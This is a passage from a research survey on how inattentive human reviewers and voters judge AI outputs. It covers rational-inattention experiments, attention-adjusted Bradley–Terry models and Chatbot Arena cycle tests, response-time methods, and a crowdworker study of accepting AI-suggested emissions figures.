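Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a satisficing reviewer reads every output for a minute and catches 70% of errors. They accept the other 30% whether the AI is right 50% or 95% of the time, so if the AI improves from 50% to 95%, the number of wrong outputs they accept falls from 15 per hundred outputs to 1.5. With the same improvement, the rationally inattentive reviewer goes from accepting 12% of errors to accepting all of them. A developer could tell the two kinds of reviewer apart by changing how often errors occur, while keeping them equally hard to spot, and checking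 whether the share that reviewers miss stays the same.

Doubling the pay makes the Shannon reviewer work harder, but it makes a satisficer work harder only if it also raises the satisficer's target. A satisficer takes the first acceptable option on a list, so order matters, whereas the Shannon model gives no advantage to an early position in itself. The two also differ on tasks that are too hard. In simulations by Shinriki and colleagues, a satisficing learner whose target was out of reach kept exploring without settling, while the Shannon reviewer gives up on such a task and falls back on the default. Krosnick's survey respondents do less when a question is hard, so in this respect they resemble the Shannon reviewer more than Simon's apartment hunter.

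Dean and Neligh treat satisficing as a special case of rational inattention, because stopping at a target can be the best policy for some costs of information. They add that experiments have found satisficing when people choose among many options that are each easy to understand, but that it poorly describes choices between a few options that are hard to understand. Picking one of ten suggested email subject lines is the first kind of choice, and deciding whether a tax answer is right is the second.

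### Does attention respond to incentives?

Attention can't be observed directly, so a test has to rely on people's choices. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) provides a test of whether any cost of attention, Shannon's or another, could explain a person's choices. To pass, the person must make the best use of whatever they evidently noticed, and swapping the attention they gave to different problems must not raise their total earnings. In a simple task with two answers, the second condition means that accuracy must not fall when the reward rises.

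Dean and Neligh tested this with students at Columbia and New York University. Each screen showed 100 balls, some red and some blue, and the students had to say, for instance, whether 49 or 51 were red. They had no time limit and could have counted the balls, but very few did. Most mistakes therefore happened because students were unwilling to look longer.

In one experiment, Dean and Neligh tested whether attention adjusts at all. Students could take a safe 50 points or an option, b, that paid slightly less than 50 in one state and slightly more in the other. Finding out the state was hardly worth the effort, and students chose b only 28% of the time when it was the better choice. The researchers then added a third option that paid 100 points in the first state and nothing in the second. Now that the state mattered, students looked, and the share choosing b when it was best rose to 56%.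 If they had perceived the screen equally well throughout, a new option could only have drawn choices away from b. The experiment had just 28 participants, but the difference is large.

The next experiment measured how strongly attention responds to rewards. The 52 students could win 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for a correct answer, and each point added one percentage point to their chance of a $40 prize. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. A fixed limit on attention, as in Sims's first version, can't explain this rise. For 81% of the students, the choices were consistent with some trade-off between reward and the effort of paying attention, with no significant violations.

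The Shannon cost also fails, because it predicts a far bigger response to reward than the students showed. When two states are equally likely, it makes the log odds of a right answer proportional to the reward. Students got 67% right for 5 points, which is log odds of 0.71. A reward of 95 points is 19 times larger, so the predicted log odds are 13.5, or fewer than two mistakes in a million answers. The students' log odds rose to only 1.10, which is 75% accuracy. The Shannon cost also implies that people who get 75% right for 95 points should get barely more than half right for 5.

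Averages can exaggerate this failure, since a group of people with different attention costs responds less strongly to rewards than any one of them would. But individual students also responded weakly. In 221 comparisons between pairs of rewards for the same person, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than the Shannon model predicts and 8 a stronger one. Dean and Neligh's published version (2023) keeps the conclusion that people adjust their attention, but not as they would if its cost were proportional to Shannon's measure.

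Dasaratha and He (2026) report a similar result in *Attention and Social Learning*. They asked 600 online participants to judge whether a grid of 225 balls held more orange or more purple ones, and paid some $0.05 per correct guess and others $1.25. Paying 25 times as much raised accuracy from 63% to 69%, which multiplies the log odds of a correct guess by about 1.5. Dean and Neligh's nineteenfold increase multiplied them by nearly the same amount.

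*Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) shows that the Shannon cost implies an elasticity of attention of one, whatever the payoffs and prior beliefs. Measured by log odds, the elasticity in the two experiments is about 0.15 and 0.13. If the reviewer's attention responded as weakly as that of Dean and Neligh's students, doubling the value of a right verdict would raise the threshold for accepting without checking from 0.88 to about 0.90. Under the Shannon model, the threshold would rise to 0.98. The survey evidence is consistent with a weak response, since it supports difficulty more strongly than lack of interest as a cause of satisficing.

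### Do people stop looking when errors are rare?

Dean and Neligh's third experiment comes closest to the reviewer's situation. A right answer always paid $10, but the first state had a 50%, 60%, 75% or 85% chance of being the true one, and the 54 students knew the chance. The second state corresponds to an error by the AI. As it became rarer, the students missed it more often, wrongly choosing the first answer in 29%, 38%, 40% and then 51% of the cases where the second state was true.

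The students' behavior changed in the same direction as in the reviewer's table, but more gradually. Each student's accuracy at even odds gives a threshold probability for the first state, above which that student should stop looking. Dean and Neligh estimate that 38 of the 54 students had passed their threshold when the first state's probability reached 85%. If all 38 had then chosen the first answer every time, students overall would have missed the second state at least 70% of the time. Only 29% of those who should have stopped did so completely, and 13% of those who should have kept looking stopped. The thresholds are rough estimates, and an occasional easy screen would tempt students to look again, so Dean and Neligh regard this success rate as a lower bound.

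Many people may instead never stop checking entirely. For 43% of the students in this experiment, the best description was effort that rises as a power of the amount of information. If that power is above 1, the first bit of information takes almost no effort, so a quick look is always worthwhile. Checking would then decline gradually as the AI improved, rather than stop at the 0.88 threshold, and people would still catch a few errors at 90% accuracy.

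Inspectors outside the economics laboratory also seem to have trouble with rare errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on the oversight of AI output, notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so checking very accurate output can become more expensive. This agrees with the Shannon model's prediction, although inspectors could be missing rare targets because they fail to perceive them, not because they decide to look less. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI gets better. By the reviewer's formula, a right verdict must be worth more than 2.9 to keep a reviewer looking at an AI that is right 95% of the time, and more than 4.6 at 99%. Since real people respond so weakly to rewards, the pay might have to rise much faster than that.

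### Subtle errors and second opinions

The Shannon cost doesn't depend on how alike two things look. Telling 49 red balls from 51 costs as much as telling 10 from 90, provided the payoffs and the odds are the same. The results of Dean and Neligh's last experiment, with 23 students, contradict this. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each ball that the number of red balls moved away from 50. A difference of three balls therefore raised accuracy by roughly as much as the nineteenfold increase in reward had, though the two experiments used different students and slightly different tasks. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) is one of several attempts to build a cost that avoids this problem.

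This means that the reviewer's λ can vary with the kind of error. Suppose it is 1 for glaring errors, such as an answer in the wrong language, and 2 for subtle ones, such as an expired tax exemption. The reviewer would stop checking at 88% accuracy if an AI made only glaring errors, and at 73% if it made only subtle ones. They would therefore check an AI that is right 80% of the time for glaring errors but not for subtle ones. Reviewers may also be more likely to miss errors in unexpected places. Maćkowiak and colleagues mention a 1977 experiment in which people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual part of the screen, although the Shannon cost predicts no difference.

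Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the entropy cost to work best when people can ask exactly the question they want answered, and worse when they have to scan or count. A user can come close to asking that exact question when an answer links to the right paragraph of the tax code, but has to do something closer to scanning when it runs to six paragraphs without sources. Maćkowiak and colleagues also expect rational inattention in general to suit repeated decisions, since practice teaches people where to look. That description fits a rater with hundreds of similar items better than a user with one unfamiliar question.

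Many reviewers also know that someone else will look at the same item. Under a wide class of attention costs, including Shannon's, people should look at least as hard when the other person's judgment is less reliable. Dasaratha and He tested this on 393 further participants, who studied a grid, saw an earlier participant's guess and then gave a final answer for a $0.50 bonus. They knew whether the earlier participant had earned $0.05 or $1.25 per correct guess. Those who saw a low-paid participant's guess did not look harder, and spent significantly less time on the grid. The comparison is somewhat confounded, because they had also just done two practice rounds at the low rate themselves.

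This may be partly because many participants didn't expect pay to matter. Only 55% predicted that the better-paid group would be more accurate, and when two earlier guesses conflicted, participants gave more weight to the better-paid one just 42% of the time. A developer who adds a second, more hurried reviewer can't assume that the first will notice and compensate.

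## Votes between two chatbot answers

When voters split almost evenly between two chatbot answers, the answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few voters noticed. Xing's paper starts from the reviewer's problem in the last section and works out what a reward model learns when a developer can't tell these two cases apart.

### A default, an attention multiplier and a value gap

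Xing writes the log odds that a voter picks one answer over another as

log odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value between the two answers that the voter would find after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β sets how much that difference affects the vote, and is 0 for a voter who doesn't look. The default η covers whatever affects the vote regardless of value, such as the answers' order or format.

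Suppose the correct tax answer is worth 2 points more than the wrong one. Careful voters, with a β of 1, choose it 88% of the time, while hurried voters, with a β of 0.1, choose it only 55% of the time. If the wrong answer also reads better, giving it a default advantage of 0.5, hurried voters choose the correct answer 43% of the time and careful voters still choose it 82% of the time.

The reviewer's choice rule, written in log odds, has the same form as the equation, with 1/λ in place of β and the reviewer's overall acceptance rate setting the default. But that rule holds for one fixed set of facts, while Xing applies the equation to the overall vote on a pair and lets the default include effects that the Shannon model leaves out. Xing says that rational inattention motivates this form but doesn't prove it. Because β can take any value, the weak response to pay in the ball-counting experiments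 doesn't refute the equation, but the equation also predicts little until someone measures β.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

A pair of answers can be hard to judge because they are close in value or because the difference between them is hidden. A gap of 0.2 with an attention multiplier (β) of 1 and a gap of 2 with a β of 0.1 both give the better answer 55% of the votes. The Bradley–Terry model has no attention multiplier and no default, so its estimate of the gap is 0.2 in both cases. This is correct for the close pair, where a developer who trains on the worse answer loses little, but it is only a tenth of the true gap when the difference is hidden.

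Xing expects hidden differences to matter most for safety, because the outputs that most need checking include fluent answers that are subtly misleading and plans that help now but create risks later.

Low attention leaves the ranking correct if it is equally low for every pair. With no defaults and the same β throughout, all the gaps between answers shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. The ranking can go wrong when voters pay more attention to some pairs than to others.

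### How correct majorities can give a wrong ranking

Xing has an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults. Voters easily see that B is better than C, perhaps because the two are laid out alike and the mistake in C stands out. They find A harder to compare with either. At one of the attention levels that Xing considers, the votes and the fitted Bradley–Terry scores come out as follows:

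| Pair | True gap | Attention (β) | Votes for the better answer | Share the fitted scores imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The majority picks the better answer every time, but the fitted scores rank B, the second-best answer, first. The scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

When every pair of answers gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their total wins. With 100 votes per pair, A wins 60 against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins 40 against A and 88 against C, for a total of 128. B ranks above A because it beats C by a wider margin, even though A wins most of the votes between A and B. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to write answers like B.

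The learned scores depend on which pairs the developer chooses to compare as well as on the voters' judgments. If most of the votes were between A and B, the scores would fit those votes more closely and A would come first.

### The cycle test

A developer can check for this kind of inconsistency without knowing the true values. If each answer has a single score, the log odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log odds of A over C. In the example, the first two are 0.4 and 2.0, which implies log odds of 2.4 for A over C, or a 92% vote. The actual vote was 60%, with log odds of 0.4, so the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 2.0 instead of zero.

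Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if the sum is zero around every such loop. Votes can fail this test even when voters rank the answers consistently, with no cycle of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the example, only the sizes of the majorities conflict.

The cycle test detects uneven attention but misses a shortcut that all voters share, so votes can pass it even when the scores are wrong. Suppose each answer gets a fixed bonus for polish, and the wrong tax answer's bonus is 1.5 points larger than the correct one's. If the correct answer is worth 1 point more and β is 1, the log odds of the correct answer winning are −0.5, and the wrong answer gets 62% of the votes. Each answer's bonus is the same in every comparison, so the log odds around every loop sum to zero. Bradley–Terry fits these votes perfectly but gives the wrong answer the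 higher score.

### Why votes alone can't separate value, attention and defaults

Even perfect knowledge of the vote shares would leave the true values undetermined. Each row of this table, with invented numbers, produces the same 55% vote for the first answer:

| True gap in favour of the first answer | Attention (β) | Default (η) | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
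| 2 | 1 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the first answer is the worse one. Xing shows that for any set of votes and any choice of true values and attention levels, some set of defaults will reproduce the data. If a developer knew that there were no defaults, they could tell from the majority on each pair which answer was better, but not by how much. A larger reward model can't solve this problem, since it would fit all four explanations equally well.

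A developer can look for a hidden difference between two answers by changing how much attention voters give them. For the tax answers, half the voters could get a link to the relevant page of the tax office's website. If the correct answer's share rises from 55% to 85% in that group, the difference was hidden. If it stays at 55%, the answers are probably close or the page didn't help. Under Xing's equation, the default cancels out when the groups are compared, as long as the link doesn't change it, so the direction of the shift shows which answer is better.

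### What low attention does to the number of labels

If β is 0 and there is no default, each vote is a coin toss and carries no information about value. Statisticians usually regard near-even pairs as the most informative to label because their votes are hardest to predict, but that advice fails when the votes are unpredictable because voters aren't paying attention.

One label contains at most β²/4 of information about the value gap, where β is attention. Attention is squared because a small change in the gap changes the log odds by β times as much, and the information depends on the square of that change. Halving attention therefore quadruples the number of labels needed, at least when attention is low.

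Xing gives a minimum number of labels for deciding which of two answers is better. If the true gap has size δ and the chance of error must be no more than α, then

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ × tanh(βδ/2))

With a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, this means any method needs at least 4 labels when β is 1 and at least 325 when β is 0.1. A simple majority vote would need 11 labels when β is 1 and about 1,080 when β is 0.1.

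Careful votes can take less time overall than hurried ones. Suppose a five-minute check gives ten times the attention of a thirty-second glance. Eleven careful votes would take 55 minutes, while 1,080 quick ones would take nine hours and settle the question no better. Attention may not rise in proportion to time, but the careful votes would still take less time overall if five minutes gave only four times the attention. These estimates assume that quick voters have no default that favours the wrong answer.

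### The Chatbot Arena test

Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models with Bradley–Terry scores. Xing used a public dataset of 57,477 such contests among 64 models to check whether the votes fail the cycle test.

Xing left out ties, which made up 31% of the contests. The analysis also dropped pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and kept only the largest group of models connected by the remaining pairs. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

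Xing found the scores that best fit the log odds and measured the share of the log odds' squared size that the scores could not reproduce. This cyclic share was 4.2%. Some of it is bound to be chance, because log odds estimated from a finite number of votes never fit the scores exactly. Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times, assuming the Bradley–Terry model was true and keeping the same number of votes on each pair. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one run in twenty. Under that assumption, the probability of a share at least as large as the real one was 0.008.

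The result doesn't show that inattention caused the cycles. The votes come from many people and prompts, and combining them can create cycles even when everyone pays full attention. Suppose half the voters score A 2 points above both B and C, while the other half score both A and B 2 points above C. In the combined votes, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time and A beats C 88% of the time. The two 69% rates imply that A should beat C only 83% of the time, so the combined votes fail the test even though each group's votes pass it.

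Xing acknowledges this problem and adds that the analysis covers only the pairs the platform chose to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena's rankings, lists unbiased sampling of pairs among the assumptions of a Bradley–Terry ranking.

Splitting the votes by topic weakly supports the attention explanation. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer takes the most work (a cyclic share of 8.1%, against 4.5% expected from noise). It was smaller for creative prompts and absent for mathematics. But the coding result could be chance (p = 0.088), and mathematical answers are often hard to check too. The overall result also weakened, to p = 0.06, when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model.

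### How big the misfit is

After removing noise, Xing estimates that the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per vote compared with the true vote shares. By the paper's approximation, that corresponds to a typical error of 0.085 in the log odds, or about two percentage points on a near-even pair. If the scores imply a 50% vote, the true figure might be 52%. An error this small would rarely change which of two models a user should choose.

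A larger analysis also finds a small misfit, but low attention explains it less well. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They reasoned that if low attention were the main problem, votes between models that are hard to tell apart should be closer to even than the models' scores imply. They found the opposite. The log odds in votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry predicts, and in votes between different sizes of one generation they were 1.26 times the prediction. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%.

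Their explanation is that closely related models give similar answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. This could also mean that such pairs take less attention to compare. β would then be higher for them, and Xing's equation would fit after all. Because the equation can fit either result, we can learn little about attention from the votes alone. Related models also tied more often, in about 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models. Some voters who couldn't see a difference may have declared a tie, which would leave the more attentive voters to cast the decisive votes. When Bakshi and colleagues included ties in the analysis, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

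They also tested whether a separate multiplier for each pair, as in Xing's equation, helps to predict votes. This model and other flexible ones improved the average prediction by at most 0.02% on held-out votes, and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs that weren't in the training data. A simpler correction based on how the chatbots are related moved none of them by more than three places on the leaderboard. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated chatbots, where the plain scores work well. A laboratory that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one should still compare them directly. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes would give the win rate to within 3 points.

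The errors that these tests can detect therefore do little damage to Arena's ranking. A preference for polish that all voters share would pass the cycle test, and neither analysis would detect it. The results also don't apply directly to reward models, because Arena gives each model one score across all prompts, while a reward model scores single answers to single prompts. Voters could miss an important fault in one tax answer without much effect on a model's average.

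### Response times as evidence of preference strength

Developers could respond to this problem by also recording how long each voter takes to decide. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equal, and recording the time takes no extra effort from the voter.

Xing tests the idea on an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The researchers set the angles, so the true gap in closeness between the bars is known. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while a single response time carried 0.035 bits. The same gap moved the log odds six times as much for the most responsive participant as for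 the least responsive.

Most methods for using response times rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence that drifts towards the better option, and decides when the evidence reaches a threshold. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the formulas for a value gap Δ and a threshold a:

log odds = 2aΔ

average decision time = a × tanh(aΔ) / Δ

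The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with 2a as the attention multiplier. A hasty person has a low threshold, a, and so decides faster but less consistently. If choices are recorded as +1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average time is Δ/a, the strength of the preference relative to the person's caution.

Under the formulas, decision times can distinguish some cases that votes alone can't. A careful person comparing two close answers (a gap of 0.1 and a threshold of 1) and a hasty person comparing two clearly different ones (a gap of 1 and a threshold of 0.1) both produce a 55% vote, but the careful person takes about 100 times as long on average.

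Other work uses response times to handle voters who disagree. Suppose 70% of voters prefer A by 0.5 points and 30% prefer B by 1.5, all with a threshold of 1. A wins 53% of the votes, although the average preference slightly favours B. In the model, B's supporters take about two thirds as long to decide as A's supporters, which shows that they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that times and votes together can recover the average preference, even when voters are anonymous and each makes only one choice. Its method worked on simulated data and on a dataset of choices between money now and more money later, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model can't always adapt to a new kind of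 person from votes alone, but can if it is also given response times.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that response times also help when votes are lopsided. If nearly everyone picks the same answer, more votes do little to distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one, but response times still differ between the two. The paper's method did better than learning from choices alone on simulated data and on a partly simulated task with images.

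### Where response times fall short

These results depend on assumptions that don't hold for satisficing voters. In their main analyses, all three papers give everyone the same threshold, so the methods treat a fast vote as a strong preference. In the formula of Echenique and colleagues, a vote cast for the more fluent tax answer after thirty seconds gets more than ten times the weight of a vote cast after five minutes. If half the voters checked properly and chose the correct answer, while the other half quickly chose the more fluent but wrong one, the votes would be even, but the formula would favour the wrong answer. The paper discusses adjustments for thresholds that differ between people, but a developer would need some way to tell whether a fast vote came from a strong preference or from a lack of checking.

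Response times also can't reveal a difference that the voter doesn't notice. If the expired tax exemption looks valid, even a patient voter has no reason to favour the correct answer, and takes as long as they would over two equally good answers. In the bar experiment, larger differences were easier to see, but a subtle error in a six-paragraph answer can matter a lot and still be hard to spot. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that response times add little when preferences are weak and votes are close to even, which is also where hidden differences are most likely.

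Response times barely improved predictions in the one test here that used real judgments of chatbot answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models to score two answers further apart when people had chosen between them faster. To allow for differences between people and texts, it compared times only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length. With simulated times, the method needed 61 to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to reach the same accuracy. On MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 annotators, it predicted 72.4% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 72.2% when the order of the comparisons was random.

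This may be partly because the dataset's recorded times included the time annotators spent rating the strength of their preference and giving reasons. Even without those tasks, the times would include reading, which depends on the text. Kaufmann and colleagues got much better results when they replaced time with agreement among the four annotators of each pair. This raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test for reward models, by 3 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. But like any vote count, agreement can't distinguish four careful annotators from four who took the same shortcut.

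Eye tracking could show more directly whether someone read the passage that matters, but so far it has given only faint signals. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded 24 people as they judged pairs of chatbot answers. The participants skipped about half the words, though people skip many short words in ordinary reading too. They looked slightly longer at each word of the answers that an earlier group of raters had rejected. In the bar experiment, by contrast, people tended to choose the item they had looked at longer, so a long look can go with either approval or rejection, depending on the task.

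In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) improved a reward model's accuracy by adding eye-movement features, which came from models that generate likely eye movements. These features may help a reward model process text, but they can't show whether a particular rater spent five minutes or thirty seconds on the tax answers.

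## Crowdworkers correcting AI-suggested labels

Many labels have a right answer, so researchers can count the AI mistakes that people accept and the good suggestions that they reject. Votes on chatbot answers can't show how many good answers people overlook, because no one knows how much better one answer really is than another. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds of labeling error in an experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Their first preregistered hypothesis, drawn from survey research on filter questions, was that people will correct an AI less often if each correction means extra work.

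### Checking figures in emissions tables

Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, showing greenhouse gas emissions by year and "scope". Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, scope 2 the electricity it buys and scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as business travel. Each table came with a claim, such as that the AI had found scope 3 emissions of 533 tonnes in 2020, and the participant marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the claims themselves rather than using an AI's output, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables. Experts had already established the right values.

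The researchers varied three things at random:

- Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- Half saw three wrong suggestions at the start, and the others saw three right ones.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone saw the same last seven tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with right ones, in random order. The results count only these seven. Accuracy is the share of the seven suggestions that a participant judged correctly. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions they accepted, and overcorrection is the share of right suggestions they rejected.

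### Fewer corrections without lower accuracy

Participants who had the extra work of typing in the value accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as predicted, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Overall, they were slightly more accurate than the others (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028).

The difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression that adjusted for time spent, attitudes to AI and demographics. The full estimates are in Beck's (2025) dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, which contains an earlier version of the study. Among participants with no bonus offer and no early errors, having to supply the value lowered the odds of rejecting a suggestion by 14% and the odds of overcorrection by 21%. It raised the odds of undercorrection by 11%, but that increase could be due to chance. The evidence that people reject fewer suggestions when rejecting takes more work is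 therefore stronger than the evidence that they miss more errors.

An example shows how corrections can fall without lowering accuracy. The numbers are invented, but they give about the same accuracy as the experiment. Suppose 100 people in each group judge the seven tables:

| | Only mark errors | Supply the right value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 400 | 124 | 140 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 300 | 111 | 90 |
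| All rejections, out of 700 | 387 | 350 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 67% |

The second group rejects 37 fewer figures, 16 of them wrong and 21 correct, so its accuracy is slightly higher.

The model of the inattentive reviewer predicts a similar pattern. When the AI is right half the time, a small penalty of 0.1 for each rejection lets slightly more errors through but also lowers the share of correct outputs rejected from 12% to 10%, so accuracy stays at 88%. The fall in overcorrection supports the theory, because a person who wants to avoid the work of rejecting suggestions will reject fewer good ones too.

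The requirement may also have helped people judge the suggestions. Someone who suspects that 533 is wrong has to look for a better figure, and may find none and accept the suggestion. Beck reports that participants took longer when they had to supply values, although they spent some of that time typing. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of this second look from that of reluctance to do the extra work. A developer could separate the two by asking some people to type in the value they read from the table whether or not they agree with the AI. Accepting and rejecting would then take about the same effort, and everyone would have to look up the figure.

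Two equally accurate sets of labels can have different effects on a model trained on them. When a reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion, the AI's mistake enters the training data as a human-approved label. In the invented example, the number of such labels rises from 124 to 140. A model trained on them would learn to repeat those mistakes, particularly if the AI keeps making the same kind. A wrong rejection instead discards a correct figure or replaces it with whatever the reviewer typed. The extra work therefore shifts the labels towards the AI's answers even when overall accuracy doesn't change.

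Others have cited the experiment mainly for its less certain result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, because participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. That summary omits the fall in overcorrection, as does the abstract of the journal version, in which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) report fewer corrections and more accepted errors.

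### Errors that most people miss

People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of wrong digits, which they could spot by comparing two numbers, and about 77% of errors where the AI had taken a real figure from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

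People did even worse on a table from BlackBerry, where the AI's figure was right but only 21% accepted it. The table listed both "location-based" and "market-based" scope 2 emissions, and participants had to know the difference. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that another company's report might have been a better choice.

That one table may have had a large effect on the results. If the four wrong suggestions included one error of each type, then judging by the detection rates, BlackBerry produced about four fifths of all overcorrections. Much of the fall in overcorrection, which helped keep accuracy steady, could then have come from people being less willing to reject a single confusing figure. If the experiment were repeated with three ordinary correct suggestions, there would be much less overcorrection to reduce, and the requirement might lower accuracy.

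Participants had only two options, so guessing would have detected 50% of the errors. Detection rates of 31% and 21% mean that most people made the same mistake, and adding reviewers makes such mistakes harder to remove. If five people judge each item independently and the majority decides, they catch about 96% of the wrong digits but only 18% of the errors that depend on the rules, which is less than one reviewer working alone would catch. A developer can use extra votes to catch more wrong digits, but needs better instructions or reviewers who know the subject to catch more of the errors that depend on the rules.

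### Did ability or effort limit accuracy?

The bonus made no meaningful difference to any of the measures. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already doing their best and were limited by the difficulty of the task. Some participants wrote to say they enjoyed the work, and many spent longer on each table than the researchers had expected. Accuracy also varied greatly between tables, which it wouldn't have if many people had clicked the same answer every time.

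But the bonus was too small to test this explanation well. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the fee. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the sum may have been too low or seemed out of reach. In the ball-counting experiments, even much larger rewards raised accuracy only a little.

Other results suggest that effort mattered. In Beck's regression, participants in the three slower quarters had 42 to 48% lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion than those in the fastest quarter. The three slower quarters hardly differed, so extra time seems to have helped only up to a point. This may be why the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Slower participants may also have been more careful in general. Still, having to type a single number changed participants' verdicts, which probably would not have happened if everyone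 had been working as hard as they could.

Participants therefore probably failed on the rule-based tables mostly because they lacked the ability to judge them, while they more likely missed 18% of the wrong digits through inattention. Higher pay would at best reduce the inattention. Response times couldn't be used to identify unreliable labels, since participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether their verdict was right or wrong.

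One result seems to contradict the theory, which predicts that a bonus would make people more willing to do the work of correcting. In Beck's regression, having to supply the value reduced corrections more among those who could win a bonus. Beck finds this hard to interpret. It may be due to chance, because the regressions tested 16 combinations of conditions and only two were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one.

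### Why early errors made no difference

The second hypothesis was that the first three suggestions would shape how people treated the rest. The theory predicts a large effect. Suppose a reviewer starts out considering every level of AI accuracy equally likely. After three right suggestions they should expect the AI to be right 80% of the time, and after three wrong ones only 20%. The reviewer in the earlier example would then accept 53% of errors in the first case and less than 2% in the second. In the experiment, the two groups had nearly the same rates of undercorrection, overcorrection and accuracy.

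Beck and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have had firm opinions about AI that three tables couldn't change, or they may have judged each table without considering the earlier ones. The second explanation would fit Simon's satisficer, who checks the same amount however often the AI is wrong. Removing the participants who gave the same verdict on all ten tables didn't change the result.

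The test was also weak. Participants apparently got no feedback, so they could learn from the early errors only if they noticed them. Everyone then saw four wrong suggestions in the next seven tables, which made the groups' experiences more alike. By the end, the AI had been wrong four times out of ten for one group and seven times out of ten for the other, so its accuracy was far below the 88% at which the reviewer in the example stops checking. The result is evidence against a strong effect of first impressions, but it doesn't show whether people stop checking an AI that is right 95% of the time. Testing that would require a much longer task in which errors are rare.

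Ten tables were also too few to tire people out, and the software didn't record the order of the last seven. Participants averaged 71 seconds per table on the first three and 48 on the later ones, which could mean they were learning the task or paying less attention.

### Trust in AI

About 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more of its errors and were less accurate overall. In Beck's regression, people at or above the median had 38% higher odds of undercorrection than those below it, and 11% lower odds of overcorrection.

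This fits the theory better than the result for early errors does, since a reviewer who believes an AI is usually right has less reason to check. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from other people in ways the survey didn't measure. In Beck and colleagues' table, performance differs more by time spent and by some demographic traits than by attitude, although they call attitudes the strongest predictor.

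The sceptics' advantage also depended on how often the AI was wrong. Suppose sceptics accept 30% of wrong suggestions and reject 35% of right ones, while people who like AI accept 37% and reject 32%. These numbers are invented, but the gaps are close to those in the regression. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, sceptics get 68% of verdicts right and the others get 65%. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, sceptics would get 65% right and the others 68%. Sceptics would still catch more of the AI's errors, so a developer who worries about those errors entering the training data might prefer them anyway.

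### How suggestions change the labels

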